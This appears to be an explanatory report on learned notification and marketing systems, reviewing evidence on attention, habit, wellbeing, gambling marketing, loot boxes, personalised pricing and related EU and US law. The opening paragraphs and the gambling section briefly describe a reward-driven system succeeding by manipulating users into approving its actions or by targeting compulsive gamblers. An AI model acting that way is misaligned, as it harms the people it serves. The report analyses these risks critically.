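Turning either idea into a reward is difficult. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define success when a system can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A system judged by a person's original preferences can't help her grow out of them, while one judged by her later preferences can succeed by making her approve of whatever it did.

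Part of this problem goes away when users set the goal in advance. A reminder that helps a Spanish learner build a habit, for example, produces a change she chose. But she has not agreed to every way of producing that change, such as making her feel guilty. A shopper who installed an app to buy garden tools has not agreed to become more interested in sales.

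## Effects on attention, habits and wellbeing

Notifications can affect people even if their tastes stay the same. They can break people's concentration, lead them to use their phones longer than they meant to, or change how they feel. Psychologists and economists have tested these effects by switching off people's notifications, delaying them, or paying people to use apps less. None of these experiments compared a learned policy with another way of choosing messages. The notification experiments covered messages from friends and colleagues as well as those from companies.

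### What interruptions do to attention

A single notification disrupts attention briefly. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, describes *Attention hijacked*, an experiment by Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues on 180 university students. The students named the colour of the letters in words such as "blue" written in red, while notifications popped up on the screen. Each notification slowed them for about seven seconds, and the effect was strongest among the 60 who believed the notifications came from their own phones.

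The students normally got more than 100 notifications a day. If all of them arrived during demanding work, the students would think more slowly for about 12 minutes a day, though they wouldn't lose all of that time. Students who got more notifications and checked their phones more often were slowed more, while total screen time was a weak predictor of the slowdown. But the link with checking may exist because easily distracted people check their phones more.

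In *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) asked 221 Canadian students to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach or sight, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. Half started with the alerts-off week. At the end of each week, the students rated how often they had symptoms of inattention, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). The average was 2.38 with alerts on and 2.27 with them off. The difference was about the same for restlessness and similar symptoms.

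The gap in inattention is about 0.2 standard deviations, which means a typical student in the week with alerts would score as more inattentive than about 58% of students in the quiet week. Kushlev and colleagues report 0.44, but their formula also depends on how consistently each student's answers changed between the weeks. They found no significant difference in productivity or wellbeing.

The students felt no more interrupted in the week with alerts than they had before the study, so the experiment mainly measured the benefit of a quiet week. They also knew which week was meant to be distracting, which may have influenced their answers. In the quiet week they put their phones out of sight as well as silencing them, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

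### Batches, silence and anxiety

Holding messages back for a few hours may work better than blocking them. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues studied 237 smartphone owners in India, four-fifths of them men. After a normal week, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. People could still open any app to look for messages. The table gives differences from the group with normal notifications, in standard deviations. Differences smaller than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

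| Measure | Three times a day | Every hour | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing notifications | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.53 |
| Times the phone was unlocked | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Feeling of having used the phone too much | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day were more attentive and less stressed, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches had little effect. People who got no notifications felt less interrupted, but they concentrated no better and were more anxious. Fitz and colleagues suggest that these people were distracted by worry about missing something, which offset the benefit of fewer interruptions. The app also gave people no way to change the setting, which may have added to their anxiety.

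These results are tentative. Each group had only about 60 people, and the researchers compared them on more than 20 measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They also excluded the 31% of participants who completed too few daily surveys, although this share was similar in the groups with altered and normal notifications.

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a newer preregistered trial of 205 people, supports the finding that turning off notifications has drawbacks. Some participants turned theirs off for a week. Phone records showed no change in their screen time or in how often they checked their phones, and they did not feel less distracted, more productive or more in control. They said checking felt less like a habit, but their fear of missing out increased.

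In both trials, removing all notifications didn't clearly reduce checking and made people worry about what they were missing. Neither trial tested removing only marketing messages. Someone who worries about missing a message from her child's school may not care about missing a coupon, so silencing only the coupons might bring some of the benefit without the anxiety.

The benefit of three daily batches also depends on every app keeping to the same schedule. One company can't produce that benefit by spacing its own messages six hours apart, because other apps will send theirs in between.

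### Separating habit from lack of self-control

Time spent on an app can rise because of habit, self-control problems or both. In economics, habit means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later. A self-control problem means that the person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone need not be harmful, since people also get into the habit of things they are glad to do.

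*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment designed to measure each separately. The researchers recruited 1,933 American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram and recorded how long each person spent on their phone using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average was 153 minutes a day.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, the group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This lasting difference suggests that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

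To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly selected group a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. People weren't paid to use the tool, so setting a limit suggests that they expected to use an app for longer than they planned. About 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

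Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results to estimate how much long-run use comes from lack of self-control. Of the 56-minute cut, 19 minutes carried over into the next three weeks, or 0.34 minutes for each minute cut. In their model, about 6.4 minutes of the later 12-minute gap follow from the 19-minute reduction just before it (19 × 0.34), and the other 5.6 come directly from the original cut (56 × 0.10).

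Adding up these fading effects, a lasting cut of one minute a day weakens the habit enough to remove about another half a minute. That half-minute removes another quarter, and so on. The limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks, so the full long-run reduction is roughly

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 48 minutes a day

"Digital Addiction" is the source of the widely quoted estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment measured a 16% reduction in use from app time limits, and the rest of the estimate is a forecast. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, which counts against the forecast, because the effect should have grown if habits fade as the model assumes. People also moved about 12 minutes a day from the restricted apps to others.

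But the estimate could also be too low. It assumes the limits removed every lapse of self-control, although many people extended their limits when they ran out. Allcott and colleagues got higher figures under most of the alternative assumptions they tried. The volunteers were not typical of American adults, and the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more. The researchers didn't change anyone's notifications, so the study doesn't show how many of the 48 minutes began with a notification.

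### Limits that people don't keep

A limit helps much less when someone else chooses it and nothing enforces it. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four attempts to repeat an influential 2018 experiment in which students who cut down on social media became less lonely. In the first three, researchers recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who had been using social media for nearly three hours a day, and asked some of them to limit it for three weeks, generally to half an hour a day. Of the 346 people with a limit who sent in later data, only 10% kept to it for even one week.

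The fourth study, with 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and added daily reminders. More than half of those with a limit never kept to it, and only two people kept to it every day. Wellbeing did not improve in any of the studies, but hardly anyone cut down by much, so the studies can't show how a larger reduction would have affected it.

These failures suggest that people who aren't trying to cut down won't do so just because a researcher asks. They don't contradict *Digital Addiction*, where people chose their own limits and the phone enforced them. Even people who do cut down may not feel they have solved the problem. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users, half of whom got full-screen reminders when they passed time limits they had set themselves. The group that got reminders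 spent about 29 minutes a day less on the app that troubled them most, but their scores for problematic social media use did not fall significantly.

### Adolescents and heavy users

The participants in *Digital Addiction* were adults with an average age of 34. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment on 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17, who spent an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. For two weeks, an app only recorded their use. For the next four weeks, it also interrupted them in one of three ways when they opened a social media app. Some had to wait six seconds and then confirm that they wanted to open it. Others had to enter how long they planned to stay. The rest were interrupted only every fifth time, when they had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt.

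Waiting reduced daily use by 36% and planning reduced it by 31%, while the questions about motives made little difference. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a paper on the same experiment, gives slightly higher figures of 38% and 34%. With the six-second wait, the teenagers opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. This suggests that much of the checking was automatic, since such a small obstacle prevented it.

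The heaviest users cut down the most, by 42% with waiting and 37% with planning. For someone who spends 4 hours and 20 minutes a day on social media, either reduction is more than an hour and a half a day. Planning also reduced use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control, compared with 25% among those with high self-control.

The experiment had no untreated control group, so it measured reductions against each teenager's earlier use. People who use social media unusually heavily for two weeks tend to use it less afterwards anyway, which may exaggerate the effect on heavy users. The group that answered questions every fifth time provides a partial check, because its heavy users changed their use much less.

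Using social media for about an hour less each day did not change how the teenagers rated their wellbeing, social connections or satisfaction with social media. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change. The gap between their last use at night and first use in the morning grew by about 15 minutes. The researchers treat this as possible extra sleep, but they did not measure sleep.

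### What an average can hide

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the authors' earlier experiment, reports that lack of self-control added 48 minutes of use a day on average, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company or regulator that looked only at the average would wrongly think the problem was moderate for everyone.

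Cutting down also helped some people more than others. Allcott and colleagues calculated a single score from people's answers about phone addiction, wellbeing and whether they used their phones as they wished. The bonus and the limits each raised this score two to three times as much among people who scored high for addiction at the start as among those who scored low. The same was true of people who had said they wanted to use their phones less.

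A small average effect can hide serious harm to some users. In a large study, Allcott, Lazer and colleagues (2025) report that people who left Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election improved by 0.041 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. Suppose that Instagram lowers the mood of one user in ten by 0.4 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. That would be a serious problem for many people, but the average effect would be 0.04, about the same as if every user's mood were lowered by a barely noticeable amount.

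In that study, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25. People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations, and that effect came mainly from people over 35. The researchers call these group comparisons exploratory, meaning that they looked for differences and may have found some by chance.

A notification system cannot distinguish people who are avoiding an app to cut down on their use from people who are just busy. Douyin's system becomes more likely to notify a normally active user who hasn't opened the app by evening, so it may be most likely to notify her on the days when she is trying hardest to stay away. No one appears to have tested how often this happens or how much it matters, and the notification trials did not report separate results for people who were trying to cut down.

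### Is it addiction?

People disagree about the word "addiction" partly because they define it differently. Allcott and colleagues use the economic definition, in which a product is addictive if people form a habit of using it and use it more than they would choose in advance. Their experiment found both habit formation and overuse. In their first survey, 41% of participants also reported often or always having at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phone or trying and failing to use it less.

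In psychiatry, addiction means having difficulty controlling a behaviour and persisting in it despite harmful consequences. The main American diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The participants' other answers suggest that many were not addicted in this sense. About 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

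The word "addiction" may do harm. The magazine Nautilus describes an experiment in which researchers prompted some Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction before assessing it. These users felt less in control and blamed themselves more than those who assessed their use first, but they also wanted more strongly to cut down. The researchers argue that most overuse is habit, and that people can reduce it by changing their surroundings, for example by turning off notifications. *Beyond the Buzz* found that turning off notifications did not reduce use. However, the Danish experiment, in which a six-second wait had a large effect, supports the broader idea that changing the surroundings can help.

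There is good evidence that many people use social media more than they want to. It does not show that they have a clinical disorder, and none of these experiments were designed to diagnose one. An app's design can make people use it more than they want to without making them ill, although regulators have begun to call some designs addictive.

### How large are the effects on wellbeing?

On average, using social media less seems to improve wellbeing slightly. *Digital Addiction* found that wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations among people paid to cut down, with about a 9% risk of a false positive after adjustment for the number of measures. These people reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Wellbeing improved by 0.04 standard deviations among people with limits on their use, which could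 be chance.

The study of people who left Facebook and Instagram gives more precise estimates because it recruited about 35,000 people, according to Northeastern University. The effects it found were even smaller. Reason (2025), a magazine sceptical of alarm about social media, points out that the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of things they had tested.

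These averages may understate the harm. Allcott and colleagues note that an improvement of 0.09 is roughly 25% to 40% of what psychological treatments such as therapy and self-help achieve, which is a lot for a few weeks of using some apps less. Three-week trials of reducing total screen time have also found small to medium improvements in depression, stress and sleep.

Experiments may understate the benefit of using social media less, because they usually remove one person while her friends stay on it. She may feel left out in a way she wouldn't if they all cut back. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which social media appeared to benefit users considered individually, but to leave people worse off overall once the effects on non-users were included.

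People can also use something too much and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that lack of self-control costs the average user about $4.62 every three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users. These benefits are a reason to reduce unwanted use rather than remove the apps, but the unwanted use is still harmful.

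### From a policy to a person's wellbeing

A learned notification policy can reduce wellbeing by increasing use only if it changes the messages people get, those messages lead to more use, and the extra use makes people feel worse. The evidence for these links varies a good deal.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A learned policy changes the messages people get | Company A/B tests | Strong, but the number can rise or fall |
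| Messages increase use of the app that sends them | Company A/B tests | Strong, though the effects are usually small |
| Messages increase total phone use | Small trials of batching or silence | Weak and mixed |
| Heavier use lowers wellbeing | Trials in which people cut down or quit | Moderate, for a small average effect |
| A learned policy changes wellbeing | None | Untested |

Twitter's best learned policy and LinkedIn's conservative one sent fewer messages than the systems they replaced, so using reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean interrupting people more. A policy that sent fewer messages, but ones people were more likely to open, might even improve concentration while increasing use of the app.

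Company tests and *Beyond the Buzz* seem to conflict on whether notifications increase use, but both may be right. A test on millions of people can detect a 0.2% change in daily users that would be too small to detect among 205. A notification can also lead someone to open one app instead of another, which gives the company an extra visit without changing the person's total screen time.

Even if extra use does lower wellbeing, the effect of one company's notifications would be very hard to detect. In *Digital Addiction*, cutting use by 56 minutes a day improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, a policy that added one minute a day would lower wellbeing by about 0.0016 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that small, an experiment would need survey responses from about 6 million people in each group. This calculation covers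 only harm from time spent, not the effects of interruptions on concentration or of late messages on sleep.

Researchers could run a more practical experiment by randomly assigning people to a learned policy or a simple sending rule for several months and asking them about concentration, sleep and unwanted use, which are likely to change more than overall happiness. They would need enough adolescents, heavy users and people trying to cut down to report separate results for each group. In the Twitter ranking experiment, people reported how individual tweets made them feel, but no published trial appears to have tracked users' wellbeing under a learned notification policy.

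## Gambling, spending and unequal discounts

A small average effect on wellbeing can hide heavy losses for a few people, and in gambling the company counts those losses as revenue. A marketing system rewarded for revenue or customer lifetime value will favour the customers who lose the most, some of whom are losing more than they can afford.

Suppose a betting company has 1,000 customers and can give out free bets that cost it £5 each. All the figures are invented.

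| Customers | Number | Weekly loss per person | Extra loss after a free bet | Company's gain per free bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 910 | £5 | £2 | −£3 |
| Keen and able to afford it | 40 | £60 | £6 | £1 |
| In trouble | 50 | £60 | £12 | £7 |

People with gambling problems make up 5% of customers. If the company invites the 90 customers who lose the most to a VIP scheme, 56% of those invited have a gambling problem. If it has 50 free bets and gives them out where they add the most profit, all 50 go to people with gambling problems. The system can do this using only data on who responds to offers, without any data on who has a gambling problem.

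A longer planning horizon may not protect these customers. Someone who loses £60 a week for a year and then closes her account in despair brings in £3,120, while a casual customer who stays for ten years brings in £2,600, or less if future revenue is discounted.

The City of Baltimore (2025) alleges in a lawsuit that DraftKings and FanDuel, two American betting companies, deliberately use algorithms to target people likely to have gambling disorders and to find the notification most likely to prompt another bet. These allegations have not been proven.

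### What Sky Betting knew about one customer

A British court case provides better evidence because the company had to disclose its records. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and early 2019. He sued the two companies behind it, Bonne Terre and Hestview, arguing that their marketing had made him gamble and lose more. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that he lost more than £45,000 over ten years, a much longer period than the case covers.

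Sky Betting kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. These included customers' favourite times to gamble and whether they were "high value". The marketing team used the data to group customers and to build *propensity models*, which predict how likely a person is to do something. One model predicted whether someone who bet before matches would also bet during them. Others predicted whether a bingo player would try side games, or identified unusually active customers to receive better offers.

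RTM received bonuses, invitations to try new products and reminders of what he could have won. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that, by his account, he got marketing emails twice a day on average. His responses went back into the data, in what the trial judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop". When he stopped using the site, the company wanted to "win back" his custom, according to documents that The Guardian describes.

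These accounts don't mention reinforcement learning. A propensity model makes a prediction, and in the examples above the marketing team decided how to use it. But a team that watches responses and adjusts its campaigns can still end up favouring whatever keeps a compulsive gambler betting.

Sky Betting also used machine learning to find customers who needed help, its head of data science said in DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers*. The company was supposed to stop marketing to people it considered high-risk, but it had set the financial triggers too high for someone on RTM's income to reach, even when he was spending everything he had. Its witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk. The company suspended RTM's account on safer-gambling grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident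 Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

### Did he consent?

The case depended on whether RTM had agreed to the cookies, profiling and marketing. He got no direct marketing when he activated his account in April 2017. In late July the company recorded a change in his preferences, and the messages began two days later. In March 2018, two months before new data-protection rules took effect, the company began asking customers to consent again. According to its records, he ticked the boxes on 6 April and chose to keep his current preferences, but he remembered none of this.

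In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that he had clicked without thinking, and that his gambling problem had made his choice less than free. All the marketing and profiling was therefore unlawful. She limited her decision to the facts of his case and noted that the industry had since changed its practices.

The judge accepted that RTM had wanted the marketing, and perhaps even craved it. Under an engagement reward, any response driven by that craving would have counted as a success.

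In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, 2026). Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking, and his gambling problem is irrelevant to whether he consented.

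Warby's main practical argument was that companies need to be able to tell whether they are complying with the law. Under the earlier ruling, a company could run a good consent process and still break the law because of an impairment it couldn't see. The opposing concern is that consent gives little protection to people whose compulsion leads them to agree. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator, proposed a compromise in which a customer's vulnerability would matter only if the company knew or should have known about it. The Court of Appeal rejected this too, partly because a company might have to prove that a customer was not impaired. It suggested that knowledge of a customer's vulnerability might instead make the use of their data unfair, even with consent.

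The appeal judges also corrected the account of how the targeting worked. According to the evidence, Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. It used cookie data for adverts on other websites and social media, but RTM had not complained about those adverts. Blocking cookies would therefore have done little to stop the company profiling him.

RTM still has open claims that the company used his data unfairly. He received permission to appeal, in part, on 28 September 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's page for *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The High Court left compensation for a later hearing, so no court has worked out how much of his losses the marketing caused.

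### A trial of opting out

One man's history can't show what he would have lost without the messages. An Australian trial led by Matthew Rockloff, *Direct gambling marketing direct harm* (2026), tested the effect of such messages on 227 people who regularly bet on sports and races. Just over half had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems. All had said they were willing to opt out of emails, texts and notifications from every betting company they used. The researchers randomly assigned 96 to opt out and provide proof, and the other 131 to carry on as usual.

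Every 48 hours for two weeks, participants reported their bets, spending and any short-term gambling harms. The group that opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer harms. The NSW Government's summary, *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm*, wrongly presents these figures as the percentages of people who cut down.

These effects are far larger than those in the notification trials, but they are imprecise. On the scale used in the analysis, the effect on spending could plausibly be anywhere from two-fifths of the estimate to more than one and a half times the estimate. The results also depend on self-reports from people who knew which group they were in. Contacting each company to refuse its messages may itself strengthen a person's resolve to gamble less. If people who failed to provide proof dropped out of the results, those left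 in the smaller group may also have been keener to cut down.

The trial is still good evidence that opting out helps people who are willing to do it, at least for two weeks. But it tested all direct marketing from betting companies, however the companies chose their messages, so it can't show whether a learned policy does more harm than a marketing team that schedules messages around sporting events.

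Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,015 regular online bettors for *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*. Bettors with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems reported receiving more marketing messages than the others. Betting companies told the researchers that they tailor messages and offers to customer profiles.

Participants then completed short surveys every two days, which produced 4,020 observations. Each extra message was associated with more bets, more spending and more harm. This part of the study was not randomised, and companies send more messages before weekends and big events, when people would bet more anyway. The trial avoids this problem because both groups had the same sporting calendar.

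Some regulators told Hing and colleagues that customers may have to unsubscribe separately from a company's emails, texts and other channels. If opt-outs are the only penalty in a marketing system's score, making it harder to unsubscribe would raise the score without making the messages any more welcome.

### Free bets and bonuses

Participants forwarded 678 messages to Hing and colleagues, and about half of these promoted an inducement. Common inducements are bonus bets, which let customers bet without staking their own money, and matched deposits, in which the company adds to what they deposit. The NSW Government reports that direct marketing of these offers carried the greatest risk of harm.

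A bonus bet costs the company less than its face value. Suppose a customer gets a £10 bonus bet at even odds with a 47.5% chance of winning. If she wins, she keeps the £10 winnings but not the stake, so the expected cost to the company is £4.75. On ordinary bets at the same odds, the company keeps 5% of the money staked on average, so it can expect to recover that cost once she has staked £95 of her own money. The company profits from the offer only if she keeps gambling, whereas a grocery coupon can save a person money on something they need.

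Inducements can also change which bets people choose. In *Sports betting incentives encourage gamblers to select the long odds*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2019) randomly offered bettors different incentives on simulated matches. The incentives led them to choose riskier bets, although the extra value gave them no financial reason to take more risk.

DataIQ's *DATA-DRIVEN BRAND MARKETER* describes a system at Sky Vegas, the same company's online casino, that looked for players on an unusually unlucky run. It credited them with a reward and sent a message within two seconds of a game's result. The aim was to keep customers, and the company excluded those it had identified as at risk of problem gambling. A reward after a run of losses arrives when a player might otherwise stop, so the exclusion protects only the at-risk players that the risk model identifies.

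### Big spenders in mobile games

Many mobile games are free to play and earn money from players who buy extra lives, virtual currency or *loot boxes*, which contain random prizes. David Zendle and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Monetisation*, analysed $4.7 billion of spending by 69 million players across 2,873 games. In some games, paying players spent similar amounts. In the most unequal group of games, the top 1% of spenders provided about 38% of the revenue. On average, they each spent about 60 times as much as the other paying players. Simulated casino games were among those that relied most on a few spenders.

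A system that chose offers by expected revenue would concentrate on the heaviest spenders. This is worrying because many of them may be problem gamblers, and they don't seem to be especially rich. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) combined surveys of 7,767 people who bought loot boxes. The top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of all spending on them. Roughly a third of this top group met the survey definition of a problem gambler, and spending had almost no relationship with income.

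The surveys relied on volunteers' own reports and can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. This distinction matters less for targeting, because a model trained on spending would favour these players either way. Neither study tested personalised offers, so the harm such offers add is unknown.

### Who pays full price

Outside gambling and games, the usual complaint about personalised offers is that they are unfair. A system trained to maximise responses gives discounts to people who might not buy without one and charges full price to people who would buy anyway.

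Suppose a shop sells coffee beans for $20 a bag and makes $12 on each. With a 20% discount, it makes $8. A loyal customer has a 60% chance of buying each month at full price and 65% with the discount, so the shop expects to make $7.20 a month from her without the discount and $5.20 with it. An occasional customer's chance rises from 10% to 25%, which raises the expected profit from $1.20 to $2. The system therefore gives the discount only to the occasional customer. The loyal customer buys about seven bags a year and pays about $29 more for them than she would with the discount.

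The learned policy at Taobao Live gave smaller discounts to heavy spenders, and the one at Lyft gave fewer coupons to regular riders. Some customers respond weakly to discounts because they are loyal, and others because they have little choice. Someone without a car may buy from the nearest shop whatever it charges, and a parent with a sick child won't wait for a sale.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on *surveillance pricing*, the use of personal data to set individual prices. They examined documents from six companies that provide pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned baskets. In one hypothetical example, a shop identifies someone as a new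 parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first.

The findings describe what the tools can do, but they don't measure how often shops charge people different prices or how much more anyone pays. The thermometer example also shows that a company can increase what a customer spends by reordering the products, without changing any prices.

Later in 2025, New York began requiring companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. That December, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price at the same time, with differences of up to 23%. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The investigation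 did not find personalised prices, but random price tests produce the data a company would need to learn how different people respond.

### When personal discounts help people with less money

Economists often reply that personal discounts can let poorer customers buy things they otherwise couldn't afford. Suppose a product costs $2 to make, and four richer people would pay up to $10 for it and four poorer people up to $5. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at $10, making a $32 profit from the richer four and selling nothing to the others. If it can offer the poorer four a price of $5, they get the product, the company makes another $12, and the richer four pay the same as before.

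The result changes if the poorer four would pay up to $7. The best single price is then $7, which earns $40 from all eight. Personal pricing lets the company raise the price to $10 for the richer four, while the poorer four gain nothing. Whether personal prices help people therefore depends on what the company would otherwise charge everyone.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) randomly varied the prices that ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website, offered to businesses, then used machine learning to set a price for each business. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would be worse off because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained.

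This result supports the economists' reply, with two limits. The best single price was well above what ZipRecruiter had been charging, so many of the customers who did better with personal prices than with that single price would still have preferred the old one. The customers were also businesses, so the study can't show how personal prices would affect poorer households.

Willingness to pay is an unreliable guide to income. In *The Tiger Mom Tax*, ProPublica (2015) found that the Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price, including in some areas with below-average incomes. The company said it based prices on local costs and competition. A retailer can check for similar effects by comparing the average price paid in richer and poorer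 areas, even if its pricing system never uses income or ethnicity.

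## What the law now requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written for systems that learn whom to message and when. Other laws restrict the data these systems use, the claims in their messages, the design of an app, or the harm that results. The law usually doesn't require a retailer to check whether its discounts leave poorer areas paying more.

### Refusing to be profiled

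The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to companies of any size that use personal data to sell to people in the EU. Anyone can object to direct marketing, and to profiling for it, at any time and without giving a reason. The company can't weigh the objection against its own interests. It must stop using the person's data for that purpose, so it can no longer use the data to calculate the best hour to reach them or the smallest discount that would bring them back.

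The right to object lets a customer stop the marketing, but not set terms such as how often messages arrive. If she wants one offer a month instead of five a week, she depends on the company to provide that option. The policy also keeps what it learned from her before she objected and applies it to other customers. It is less clear whether a company must ever retrain a model without her records.

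A separate EU directive requires consent for marketing emails. A company may email existing customers about similar products without consent if they can opt out when they buy and in every message. The directive dates from 2002, before apps sent notifications, and it is less clear how it applies to those notifications.

Both sets of rules have had some effect. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta under the UK's version of the right to object, and in 2025 Meta agreed to stop using her data to target adverts at her. The same year, France's data-protection regulator fined Google €325 million, partly for placing adverts among people's Gmail messages without consent. Neither case was about a learned sending policy. Consent also gives only limited protection to people with compulsions, as the British betting case showed.

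The regulation has a stricter rule for fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Offering a coupon would rarely qualify, but European regulators' guidance gives one marketing example that might: repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone already in financial difficulty.

About 20 American states let residents opt out of targeted advertising. Most of these laws define it as advertising based on what people do on other companies' sites and apps. A retailer that learns only from its own customers' orders and clicks generally falls outside the definition.

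### False deadlines and unwanted messages

EU law on unfair commercial practices also covers ordinary retailers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the current directive, describes the existing rules as applying to "all types of traders", including those outside the EU that target EU consumers. The current directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, and making persistent, unwanted approaches by email or other remote media.

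If a language model makes up a deadline because deadlines get clicks, the retailer that sends the message can break the law even though no employee wrote it. In 2024 the Dutch consumer regulator fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over sales practices aimed at children in its game Fortnite, including misleading countdown timers. The rule on persistent messages is harder to apply because it does not set a maximum number of messages. It is unclear whether a policy that sends daily messages to someone who ignores them all breaks the rule.

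EU law also requires online sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers don't have to say what the price would otherwise have been.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act requires marketing emails to have honest subject lines and a working way to unsubscribe, and senders must honor unsubscribe requests within ten business days. It doesn't require prior consent or limit the number of emails. The security-camera company Verkada agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million over claims that included ignoring unsubscribe requests. An older law on telephone marketing lets people sue over some unwanted texts, usually for $500 or more per text. Both laws predate app notifications, so an American adult's main protection from those is her phone's notification settings.

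### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates more of how a product works, but its strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has used them against what it calls addictive design.

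In 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can answer it. It isn't a ruling that the company broke the law, and it carries no fine. The table draws on the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

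| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features named | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations | The same four |
| Evidence the company is said to have disregarded | Minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Minors' use at night and how optimising formats such as reels could lead to excessive use |
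| Weaknesses in existing protections | Time limits are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | The same, and links to mental health resources do too little |
| Examples of changes wanted | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender less "engagement-oriented" |

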